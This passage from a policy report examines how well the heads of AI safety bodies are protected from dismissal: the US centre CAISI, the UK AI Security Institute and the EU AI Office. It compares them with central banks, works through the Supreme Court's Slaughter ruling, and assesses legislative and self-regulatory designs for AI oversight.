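- It would represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

One official did all this with a single statement. But much of the testing survived. The centre stayed inside NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with developers. NIST (2026) announced further agreements in May 2026. It also said that developers often gave the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block.

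The centre's second renaming, in autumn 2026, mattered much less. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mandate on NIST's CAISSI page is almost word for word the one Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Burns, Fall and the vacancy

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain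 risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

Mitchell (2026) gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article for the conservative news site the Daily Signal. Mitchell reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department decided to choose someone else. If the Post's account is right instead, the commerce secretary's choice of director lasts only as long as the White House accepts it.

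The dispute with Anthropic is a more likely explanation than concern about a conflict of interest, because Burns had also worked at OpenAI and the reports mention only his connection to Anthropic as the problem. A government might have a good reason to reject a director who has just left one of the companies the centre tests, since hiring from industry is a common path to capture. But agencies can usually handle such conflicts by keeping the official out of decisions about a former employer.

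His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had most recently advised the deputy commerce secretary, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, three months after selecting him. It gave no reason, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). The department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, had called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a temporary arrangement.

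Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, then also became acting head. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported more than three months later that it had not done so.

### The pause in published reports

The centre came under pressure over its publications while Fall was still in charge. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

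A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. As an example, he said CAISI's work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Members of Congress asked about the missing reports again in August.

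The centre published some work during the pause or after it ended. By early December, NIST's website listed assessments of two models that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June and August. It also listed advice on handling incidents during AI training, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, open for comment until February 2027. The entries don't show when NIST posted them, so it isn't clear whether the pause had ended or had never covered this kind of work. The only models named in the list since June are Chinese. This is consistent with a pause that applied mainly to American companies' models, but the list alone isn't enough to confirm that.

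The pause also didn't necessarily make the government's own testing worse. The NSA has more money and secrecy than CAISI, and may be better at finding dangerous cyber capabilities. The loss falls mainly on people outside the government, who can't check classified results or learn from them. Fall's presence didn't prevent the pause, so a longer term for the director probably wouldn't have either.

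### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described the order as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models altogether. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) noted that the government did not publish the order, so the public learned of it from Anthropic.

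The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the order in a letter signed by Lutnick. According to HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, the bureau relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and had never before used that provision against an AI model already on sale.

Researchers at Amazon had found that Fable 5 could do something that alarmed the White House. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS that officials then took drastic action very quickly. He said many cybersecurity experts who had seen the researchers' report thought the government had overreacted, partly because other models had similar abilities. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls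 on latest AI models*).

This dispute was about what a frontier model could do and how dangerous that was, which is the kind of question CAISI exists to answer. Yet CAISI was not central to the episode, as the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) pointed out. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) attributed power over AI policy that month to Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and a handful of advisers, some of whom disagreed with one another.

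The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after it took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). Miller (2026) reported that the department had first reviewed the national security concerns (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans.

The government had an ordinary reason to use the export bureau, which can issue binding orders while CAISI cannot. But in this episode a few senior officials could pull a leading AI model off the market, and let it return, without a published assessment from the government's own testers. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether the danger had passed, had been small from the start, or was a pretext in the government's quarrel with Anthropic.

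### Would moving closer to the White House help?

CAISI was left out again in July, when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. PYMNTS reported that the announcement did not name the centre among the agencies involved. In the autumn, the administration asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News.

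Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money, and the events of the summer give this view some support. The centre was formally part of a technical agency, at some distance from the White House, and officials made the biggest decisions without it. Advice that reaches the president may do more good than a careful public report that nobody in government reads.

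The benefits depend on who is in the White House, though. David Sacks left his role as Trump's AI adviser in March 2026, and Axios reported in June that another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, planned to leave by the end of the month. In October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A centre that relies on such patrons may have to win over new ones every few months. An informal reporting line also makes it harder for Congress to find out who told the centre to do what.

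### The UK's AI Security Institute

Closeness to a leader can help a safety body start quickly, as it did in Britain. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) began as a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government created in 2023. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. With that backing and an initial £100 million, the taskforce could recruit researchers from leading AI companies within months. Sunak announced its conversion into AISI around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park that November.

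AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no charter, no statutory duties and no legal right to test a company's models. Ministers chose Hogarth as chair, and no law stops them from replacing him. The director, who runs the institute day to day, is a civil servant. British law requires the civil service to recruit on merit, and employment law gives officials some protection from unfair dismissal, but the department can still move a director to another post.

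The institute came through its first change of government well. Labour won the July 2024 election, and Keir Starmer's ministers kept AISI and its chair. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

The bigger change came in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth stayed on and said that security had been the focus from the start. He had a point, because AISI had already been testing models for cyber, chemical and biological risks. Its mandate narrowed without a change of leader, and this did not obviously disrupt its main work. But a less sympathetic minister could use the same power to remove that work too.

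Its first director, Oliver Ilott, later left, and by late 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director. The institute had many senior researchers by then, which probably made the handover easier. In the same period, the American centre lost its founding director and received a new mandate.

Kyle said in November 2024 that legislation would make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not manage directly. That has not happened. Andy Burnham, the prime minister in late 2026, has shown a strong personal interest in AI, and the Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on it. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that he wants countries to agree on principles before Britain passes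 its own AI law. So AISI may have a powerful supporter but no protection from the next prime minister.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU laws, created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. The EU's AI Act, which became law later that year, gives the office a large role but no separate legal existence. The Act defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission.

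The office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, was already a director in the same department. The head of the AI Office has a secure career as an official but no guarantee of keeping the post. The Commission appoints its directors and can transfer them in "the interest of the service", a phrase from the EU's staff rules, and it can retire senior officials early on the same ground. An official can challenge such a decision in court, but EU judges generally allow the Commission wide discretion in organising its staff. Senior managers are in any case expected to change posts every few years.

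But no single government can order such a transfer. Commissioners serve five-year terms, and the EU's treaties forbid them to take instructions from national governments. An election in one member state doesn't give the winner control of the office, whereas an American presidential election gives the winner control of CAISI.

A new commissioner would also inherit the AI Act. For developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the Act fixes several things:

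- It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.
- Developers of such models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.
- The Commission can demand information, examine a model itself, and restrict or withdraw it from the market.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

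The powers to enforce these duties took effect in August 2026. To change the duties, the Commission needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. For instance, it had to submit a proposal to both in November 2025 to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold more easily, but Parliament or the governments can block the change.

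The Commission may investigate or fine a developer, but the Act rarely requires it to. A panel of independent scientists can warn the office about a dangerous model, and the Commission can decide not to act. A commissioner who wanted to please the industry, or to avoid a trade dispute with the United States, could leave every rule in place and open few cases. The developers' duties would still be law, so a later commissioner could start enforcing them without new legislation. That would be easier than reviving a lapsed voluntary agreement.

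The commissioner responsible for the office has already changed once. Thierry Breton, who had championed the AI Act, resigned in September 2024, and Henna Virkkunen took over the portfolio that December. Sioli stayed on as head of the office, which kept preparing to apply the Act. This is only mild evidence of resilience, because the office could not yet fine anyone, so companies and governments had less reason to press for a different head.

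The comparison between the three bodies fits a broader pattern in Rost's ratings of six arrangements for governing AI, including AISI and the AI Act. Their resilience (how well they cope with stress without relying on a single point of failure) seemed to depend more on good institutional design than their legitimacy did. Rost made all the ratings alone and presents the pattern as a hypothesis.

### How the three compare with central banks

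The index by Cukierman and colleagues allows a rough comparison between these posts and those of central bank heads. The table uses the index's items on the head's term, appointment and dismissal, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Post | Term | Appointment | Dismissal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of CAISI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Director of AISI | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Head of the EU AI Office | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
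| Chair of the Fed | 0.25 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Governor of the Bank of England | 0.75 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| President of the ECB | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

All three AI posts score 0 for term of office because no law sets one. The AI Office gets 0.25 for appointment because the commissioners choose its head together, while a single department chooses the head of CAISI or AISI. The British and EU posts score 0.17 for dismissal because staff rules and employment law give officials limited protection against losing a particular post.

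Applying the index to bodies without a statute requires some judgement. Its scale gives a full 1 if the law has no provision for dismissal, on the assumption that a central bank's head then serves out a fixed term. But if a post has no legal term and the law has no provision for dismissal, the government can dismiss the head whenever it likes. Applying the scale literally would still raise CAISI's average to 0.33, almost level with the Fed's.

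The large gap between the AI posts and the central banks would remain under any reasonable scoring, but the small differences among the AI posts could disappear under a different one. Those differences also understate the AI Office's advantage, because these items leave out the law it enforces. If rules about what a body does matter more than rules about its head, as they seemed to for central banks in rich countries, the AI Act may protect the office's work better than a fixed term for its head would.

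CAISI's turnover rate points the same way as its score. From Kelly's appointment on 7 February 2024 to 5 December 2026 is 2.82 years. Three directors left in that time (Kelly, Burns and Fall), which gives

3 / 2.82 ≈ 1.06 changes a year

The centre's turnover rate of 1.06 is higher than even the Turkish central bank's recent rate of 0.83. It falls to 0.71 if Burns never formally took up the post, as Mitchell's account suggests. It would be higher than 1.06 if the count included acting heads, such as anyone who filled in during the 14 months between Kelly's departure and Burns's arrival.

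Three departures are too few to say much about the long-run rate. If directors left at random at a constant average rate, three departures in 2.82 years would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.2 to 3.1 a year (a 95% confidence interval). Even that range is too narrow, because the departures were connected. Fall got the job only because Burns lost it, and if the post was temporary, one decision by the White House accounts for two of the three changes.

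The reasons for the departures differ too. Kelly left when the presidency changed hands, and nobody has explained publicly why Fall resigned. Only Burns's removal, which took four days, looks clearly political.

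## Can American law still protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal?

Congress could fix some of CAISI's weaknesses with a law that gives the centre permanent duties and its director a fixed term. Protecting the director from dismissal is harder. For about 90 years, Congress could require presidents to have cause before removing members of a regulatory commission. On 29 June 2026, the day it ruled for Lisa Cook, the Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three. The same reasoning would almost certainly apply to an AI regulator that makes rules or fines companies, but it might not apply to one that only tests models and publishes the results.

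### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress gave it five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, at most three of them from one party. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

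The court ruled unanimously for the estate in Humphrey's Executor (1935). The justices called the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" when it filled in the details of a law and "quasi-judicial" when it decided cases. On this view, the commissioners used none of the president's executive power, so Congress could limit his power to dismiss them. Congress later created dozens of similar agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

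In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and cited none of the statute's grounds for removal (*Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026). Slaughter won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*, but the Supreme Court then overruled that precedent.

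Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who cannot do the work alone. Officials who help use the president's power, he argued, so the president must be able to remove them. Otherwise voters could not hold anyone responsible for what those officials do. Roberts relied on a 1926 ruling about a postmaster in Oregon and on the First Congress, which set up the first departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could dismiss their heads. Even before this case, it was doubtful that Congress could protect the sole head of an AI regulator, because in 2020 the court had refused to let it protect the sole director of a consumer finance agency.

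Roberts also rejected the "quasi" categories. He wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it executes "a congressional mandate against private parties". Under what remains of the 1935 decision, Congress may protect the members of an agency only if the agency exercises no executive power.

He doubted that protected agencies are independent, because officials whom the president can't control tend to become more obedient to Congress. This is plausible for an agency that needs a new budget from Congress every year. But the argument is about which politicians should have influence, and it doesn't show that the agency would make better decisions if the president could dismiss its members.

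Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that no clause of the Constitution sets out a power to remove officials at will, and that Congress and the presidents who signed these laws were entitled to settle the matter. In her view, accountability to the president must be weighed against stability and impartiality. Presidents already influenced the FTC by choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and its priorities had shifted with each administration.

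Sotomayor also warned that other safeguards lose their effect without protection from removal. A president can get around a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can cut long terms short. By the time of the ruling, the FTC was down to two commissioners.

### A seven-member AI commission

Suppose Congress modeled an AI commission on the Fed's board, with seven members who serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. Whether the members could keep that protection against dismissal would depend on what the commission does.

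| Activity | Would the protection survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Making binding safety rules | No | Roberts called this executive "through and through" |
| Fining developers after its own hearings | No | The FTC's in-house cases counted as executive |
| Suing developers | No | Roberts placed this at the core of executive power |
| Licensing models or blocking their release | Almost certainly not | It applies a legal mandate to private companies |
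| Ordering developers to hand over models for testing | Doubtful | The ruling points both ways on investigations |
| Testing models that developers volunteer, and publishing the results | Possibly | Nobody has to obey the commission |
| Studying AI risks for Congress | Probably | It helps Congress to legislate |

Any one of the first four activities would probably void the protection. The 1935 court looked at what the FTC "predominantly" did, but Roberts said the court had long ago given up the idea of partly executive powers. A commission that spent nearly all its time on testing would still be exercising some executive power if it fined one company a year.

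If the commission lost the case, it would continue to exist. In earlier cases of this kind, the court struck out the removal clause and left the rest of the law in force. The president would then control a commission with all its original powers. Under the original law, only two of the seven terms would expire during a four-year presidency. Without the removal protection, the president could dismiss all seven members at once, though the Senate would have to confirm their replacements. Congress could write a fallback clause that ends the commission's powers to fine and make rules if a court strikes down the protection. This would stop a president from inheriting those powers, but it would also give AI companies a strong reason to challenge the law.

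A commission that only tests and publishes has a better chance of protection from dismissal. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. He cited a 1976 case about the Federal Election Commission, in which the court distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that may only assist Congress. Four other justices joined this part of his opinion. The three dissenters would allow much more independence, so they would presumably accept protection for such a body too.

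But Roberts did not decide the question, and parts of his opinion suggest the opposite. He counted the FTC's investigations of businesses among its executive powers, and elsewhere called investigative powers quintessentially executive. Sotomayor thought the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents and cannot fine anyone, was among the agencies likely to lose their independence. That board is probably the closest existing parallel to an AI testing body.

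Protection from dismissal would be easier to defend if developers took part voluntarily, the commission reported to Congress, and bad test results carried no automatic penalty. The case for it would weaken if another law banned the release of any model that failed the commission's tests, because the commission would then in effect decide what companies may sell.

Congress could also put the testers in its own branch of government. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. An AI testing unit there would be outside the president's control, but it could not enforce the law, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute laws. It would also need cooperation from the National Security Agency and other executive agencies for any classified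 work.

In all these cases, the more power a body has over companies, the less Congress can protect its head from dismissal. The Fed avoids this trade-off because the Supreme Court made an exception for it, so one possibility is to put AI oversight there.

### Could the Fed oversee AI?

The Fed's exception rests on its resemblance to the early national banks, a historical precedent that AI oversight bodies lack. In a footnote to Trump v. Cook, the Supreme Court (2026) upheld the Fed's structure with its existing enforcement powers but declined to say that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

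It isn't clear how close a new power has to be to monetary policy. Brookings gives the example of regulating hedge funds, which might qualify because it affects the supply of credit. Supervising how banks use AI probably falls within the Fed's existing powers. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon has nothing to do with interest rates, so a company the Fed fined over such a test would have a strong case against the fine. Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* predicts similar lawsuits even over some of the Fed's financial regulation.

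Giving the Fed this work could also weaken its control over interest rates. In *Can the Federal Reserve Be Split in Two?* (2025), former Fed governor Daniel Tarullo considered a similar problem with bank regulation. An executive order of February 2025 had put the Fed's regulatory work under White House review but exempted monetary policy. Tarullo argued that this division can't work, because presidents enforce their instructions by threatening dismissal and each governor holds a single seat that covers both functions. If a president could dismiss governors over regulation, a court would have to decide whether a dismissal was really about regulation or about interest rates.

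Michael Barr's case shows how hard it is to separate legal protection for the Fed's chief regulator from protection for its chair. Barr's term as vice chair for supervision was due to run until July 2026. In January 2025, after reports that Trump might try to remove him, he announced that he would give up the post but stay on the board, saying a long legal fight would distract the Fed. If he had fought, a court might have had to decide whether a president could demote the chief regulator without also gaining the power to demote the chair.

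Tarullo concluded that governors need protection from dismissal in all their roles, and that without it the only way to keep monetary policy independent might be to take regulation away from the Fed. If he is right, adding AI oversight would be a poor trade, because the AI work would gain uncertain protection while the Fed risked losing some of its own. A president annoyed by a governor's vote on interest rates could cite the governor's vote on an AI model as the reason for firing them.

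A future court might extend the exception to other work that needs nonpartisan officials, as Just Security suggests. It could also narrow the exception, and the Fed won by only five votes to four. With the present justices, protecting an AI commission would require the votes of the three Slaughter dissenters and at least two of the six justices in the majority. None of those six has indicated support for extending the exception that far.

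### What Congress can still use

Congress keeps a good deal of control over how agencies work, even where it can't control who leads them. Congress can best use this control when it creates an agency, as Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion in Slaughter helps explain. A simple majority can give an agency power, but a president who enjoys controlling that power will veto a law to take it back. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which in the House means 290 votes if every member votes, compared with 218 to pass the original law.

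The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several remaining tools, the most familiar of which is Senate confirmation. A president gains less from dismissing an agency head if senators can reject a loyalist replacement. CAISI's director doesn't need confirmation, but Congress could require it. This would lead to longer vacancies, which a president may be able to fill with an acting head. A Senate controlled by the president's party may also approve almost anyone.

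Voting rules can limit what a president gains from mass dismissals. Suppose at most four of the AI commission's seven members may belong to one party, and the president dismisses the three from the other party.

| Rule for decisions | What the remaining four can do |
|---|---|
| A majority of the members in office | Anything, if three agree |
| At least five members present, then a majority | Nothing until the Senate confirms a fifth member, whom they can then outvote |
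| At least five votes in favour | Nothing until the Senate confirms a fifth member, who then has a veto |

Under the second and third rules, the president can stop the commission from acting but can't immediately use it. Something similar happened at the National Labor Relations Board, which needs three members to decide cases. Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, leaving two, and the board could not decide cases for most of that year.

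Whether paralysis protects the public depends on what companies may do in the meantime. If they need the commission's approval before releasing a model, dismissals would delay releases and put pressure on the president to fill the seats. If they can release models unless the commission objects, a president who opposes regulation can block it by dismissing three members. A president can also look for a fifth member who formally belongs to the other party but shares his views.

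Mandatory procedures take longer to get around. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies use their powers. If a testing standard is a formal regulation, a new head who wants to weaken it usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review. The same steps slow a head who wants to strengthen the standard, which is a serious drawback in AI, where a test can become outdated within months. Procedure also does not make an agency enforce its rules because, as Roberts stressed, the executive decides how aggressively to pursue violations.

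A law could also require the testers to publish their results within, say, 60 days. Under such a law, the administration would have needed a legal basis for the pause in CAISI's reports in June 2026. Some results would help attackers, so the law would need an exception for dangerous details, which officials could apply too broadly. Congress could limit this by requiring the agency to send the full report to its committees. But the deadline would have little effect if nobody had the right to sue when the agency missed it.

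Civil-service law protects ordinary staff from dismissal, but presidents can weaken it by reclassifying jobs as policy positions. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that reclassified tens of thousands of posts in this way. Congress could declare by statute that AI testers do not hold such positions. This would make it harder to remove poor performers, and the Slaughter ruling casts some doubt on even this protection. Roberts endorsed James Madison's idea of a "chain of dependence" running from the president down to the lowest officers. Sotomayor pointed out that any protected employee with some executive power would seem to break that chain. Older rulings that allow such protection still stand, but they could be challenged.

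### How the Great American AI Act would appoint a head

On 4 June 2026, a few weeks before the Slaughter ruling, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which they had not yet introduced in Congress. Several members of both parties supported it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

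The draft would establish CAISI in law, so a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it by announcement. This provision comes from a separate Senate bill, Todd Young's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. Under both, the commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The law firm's summary mentions no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Unless a statute provides otherwise, whoever appoints an official can also remove them, so a dismissal like Collin Burns's could happen again.

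The director would have much more to do than now. Developers would report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Large developers would have to hire private auditors, called independent verification organisations, every six months. The director would license these auditors and could order extra audits.

Congress might be able to protect a director of this kind. Someone whom a department head appoints and supervises is usually an "inferior officer", and the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to limit the removal of some inferior officers with narrow duties and no role in making policy. The Slaughter ruling left this exception unresolved. A director who only ran tests might qualify, but one who licensed auditors and decided when to investigate a company probably would not. By adding these powers, the draft would make the post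 harder to protect.

The draft guards against a weak director mainly by involving other people in enforcement. The US attorney general, not CAISI, would seek penalties of up to $1 million a day in court, and state attorneys general could do so in some circumstances. Auditors could refer violations to either, and would have to if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. A director who wanted to ignore a dangerous model would therefore have trouble keeping the danger secret. But auditors who need a licence from the director may hesitate to embarrass the administration, and the president can dismiss the US attorney general too.

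The transparency and audit requirements would expire after three years. This avoids the problem Gorsuch raised, that Congress cannot take back powers it has given away, but a president could end the system by vetoing its renewal. If Congress passed the law in 2027, that decision would fall to the winner of the 2028 presidential election.

### State offices and federal override

State officials don't exercise the president's executive power, so the Slaughter ruling doesn't let a president dismiss them. California and New York have laws on frontier AI, and by June 2026 Illinois's legislature had passed a similar bill that the governor was expected to sign. All three require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

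State AI oversight also depends on who holds office. California's attorney general, who enforces the state's AI law, is elected. New York's AI office is in its Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints with the state senate's consent. A new governor or attorney general could be less interested in AI safety, just as a new commerce secretary could.

Having several states involved reduces this risk, because their laws cover many of the same companies. If each of three state offices had an independent one in four chance of no longer enforcing its law after an election, all three would stop only one time in 64. The chances are not fully independent, since a national campaign by AI companies could influence all three states. Congress could also end all three offices' work with one law.

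The Great American AI Act would come close to doing that. It would override state laws that "specifically" regulate AI model development, which it defines as what developers do before deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies the California, New York and Illinois laws as likely to be among those most affected. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI, but many laws cover both stages. A rule on chatbots, for example, may require a company to change how it trains the model. Courts would have to decide how much of such a law survives.

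The three-year override would be much narrower than the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to one. The lopsided vote suggests that overriding the states is politically difficult, and doing so requires an act of Congress. A president acting alone has weaker options. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding, but states can contest both.

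A single national standard would be simpler for developers, and federal testers can see classified information that states can't. But as drafted, the act would move much of the responsibility for frontier AI from state officials, whom the president can't dismiss, to a director whom the commerce secretary could probably dismiss. Congress could reduce the risk by overriding state laws only while CAISI meets its own legal duties, such as publishing test results on time. If a new director stopped carrying out those duties, the states' rules would apply again. Developers would have to be ready to follow either set of rules, and someone would have to judge when CAISI had failed.

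## Would a private body under government supervision be better protected?

After the Slaughter ruling, a US president can dismiss the members of almost any federal commission that regulates companies, but not the directors of a private organisation. This is one argument for giving AI oversight to a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces an industry's rules under a government agency's supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The directors of a similar body for AI would probably be safer in their jobs than the head of CAISI. But the president would still control the supervising agency, and AI companies would help choose the directors.

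### How FINRA works

Almost every firm that trades securities for the American public has to belong to FINRA. FINRA writes rules for these firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The firms fund FINRA through fees. FINRA (2026) says it accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts their use.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises all of this. FINRA has to file its rules with the SEC, which can reject most of them and change existing ones. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

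FINRA's board has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. The public governors can't have significant business ties to the firms FINRA regulates, and the board itself appoints them from candidates proposed by its nominating committee. The firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small, mid-size and large firms each voting only for candidates from their own size category. Governors serve three-year terms, at most two in a row.

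Neither the president nor the SEC appoints any of these governors. The SEC can remove one only after a hearing, and only for wilfully breaking the law, abusing the position or failing without good reason to enforce the rules.

### From a proposal to a voluntary accord

Mark Thomas, a former official at the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June and called it a "FARO", as Thomas recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a similar body. It would have independent technical experts review AI models, and the industry would fund it under federal supervision. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, usually bitter rivals, both praised the plan.

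A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, it was unclear what tests the regulator would use, who would fund it, or what the SEC's role would be. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort had stalled by late August (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

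On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord instead. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board to consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. He also suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort.

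Such an overseer has none of the protection that FINRA's governors have, because no law creates the role and the president picks the person. The accord does leave open the possibility of turning its promises into law. *Who Can Say No?* points out that bank supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and became binding later.

### A board the president can't dismiss

Thomas accepts that any agency supervising the AI body would be under the president's control. He would build the supervisor out of CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department. The independence would come from the private board, which he describes as "beyond presidential removal power". His design has several parts:

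- Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.
- Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three.
- A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. The supervisor could veto the choice.
- A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, within limits set by statute. These companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single AI developer could threaten to withhold much of the money.

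Presidents probably can't dismiss the governors of a body like FINRA, but the body Thomas describes is a harder case. In 2002 Congress created a nonprofit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to oversee the auditors of public companies. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers and struck down the rule that they could be removed only for good cause. The court distinguished the board from private self-regulatory organisations because the government had created it and the SEC appointed its members.

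Thomas's body falls somewhere between the two. The board would choose its own members, but Congress would create the body. There would be no sitting independent governors to approve the first ones, so the statute would either name them or set up a selection committee that includes the supervisor and political representatives. A company fighting a penalty could argue that these governors are government officers too.

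### What could a hostile supervisor do?

Even if the courts keep the board out of the president's reach, a new president who wants weaker AI oversight could install a like-minded supervisor. Under Thomas's design, that supervisor would have considerable power without having to dismiss anyone.

| Supervisor's power | How a hostile supervisor could use it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving new rules | Reject them all until the existing rules are out of date | The existing rules stay in force |
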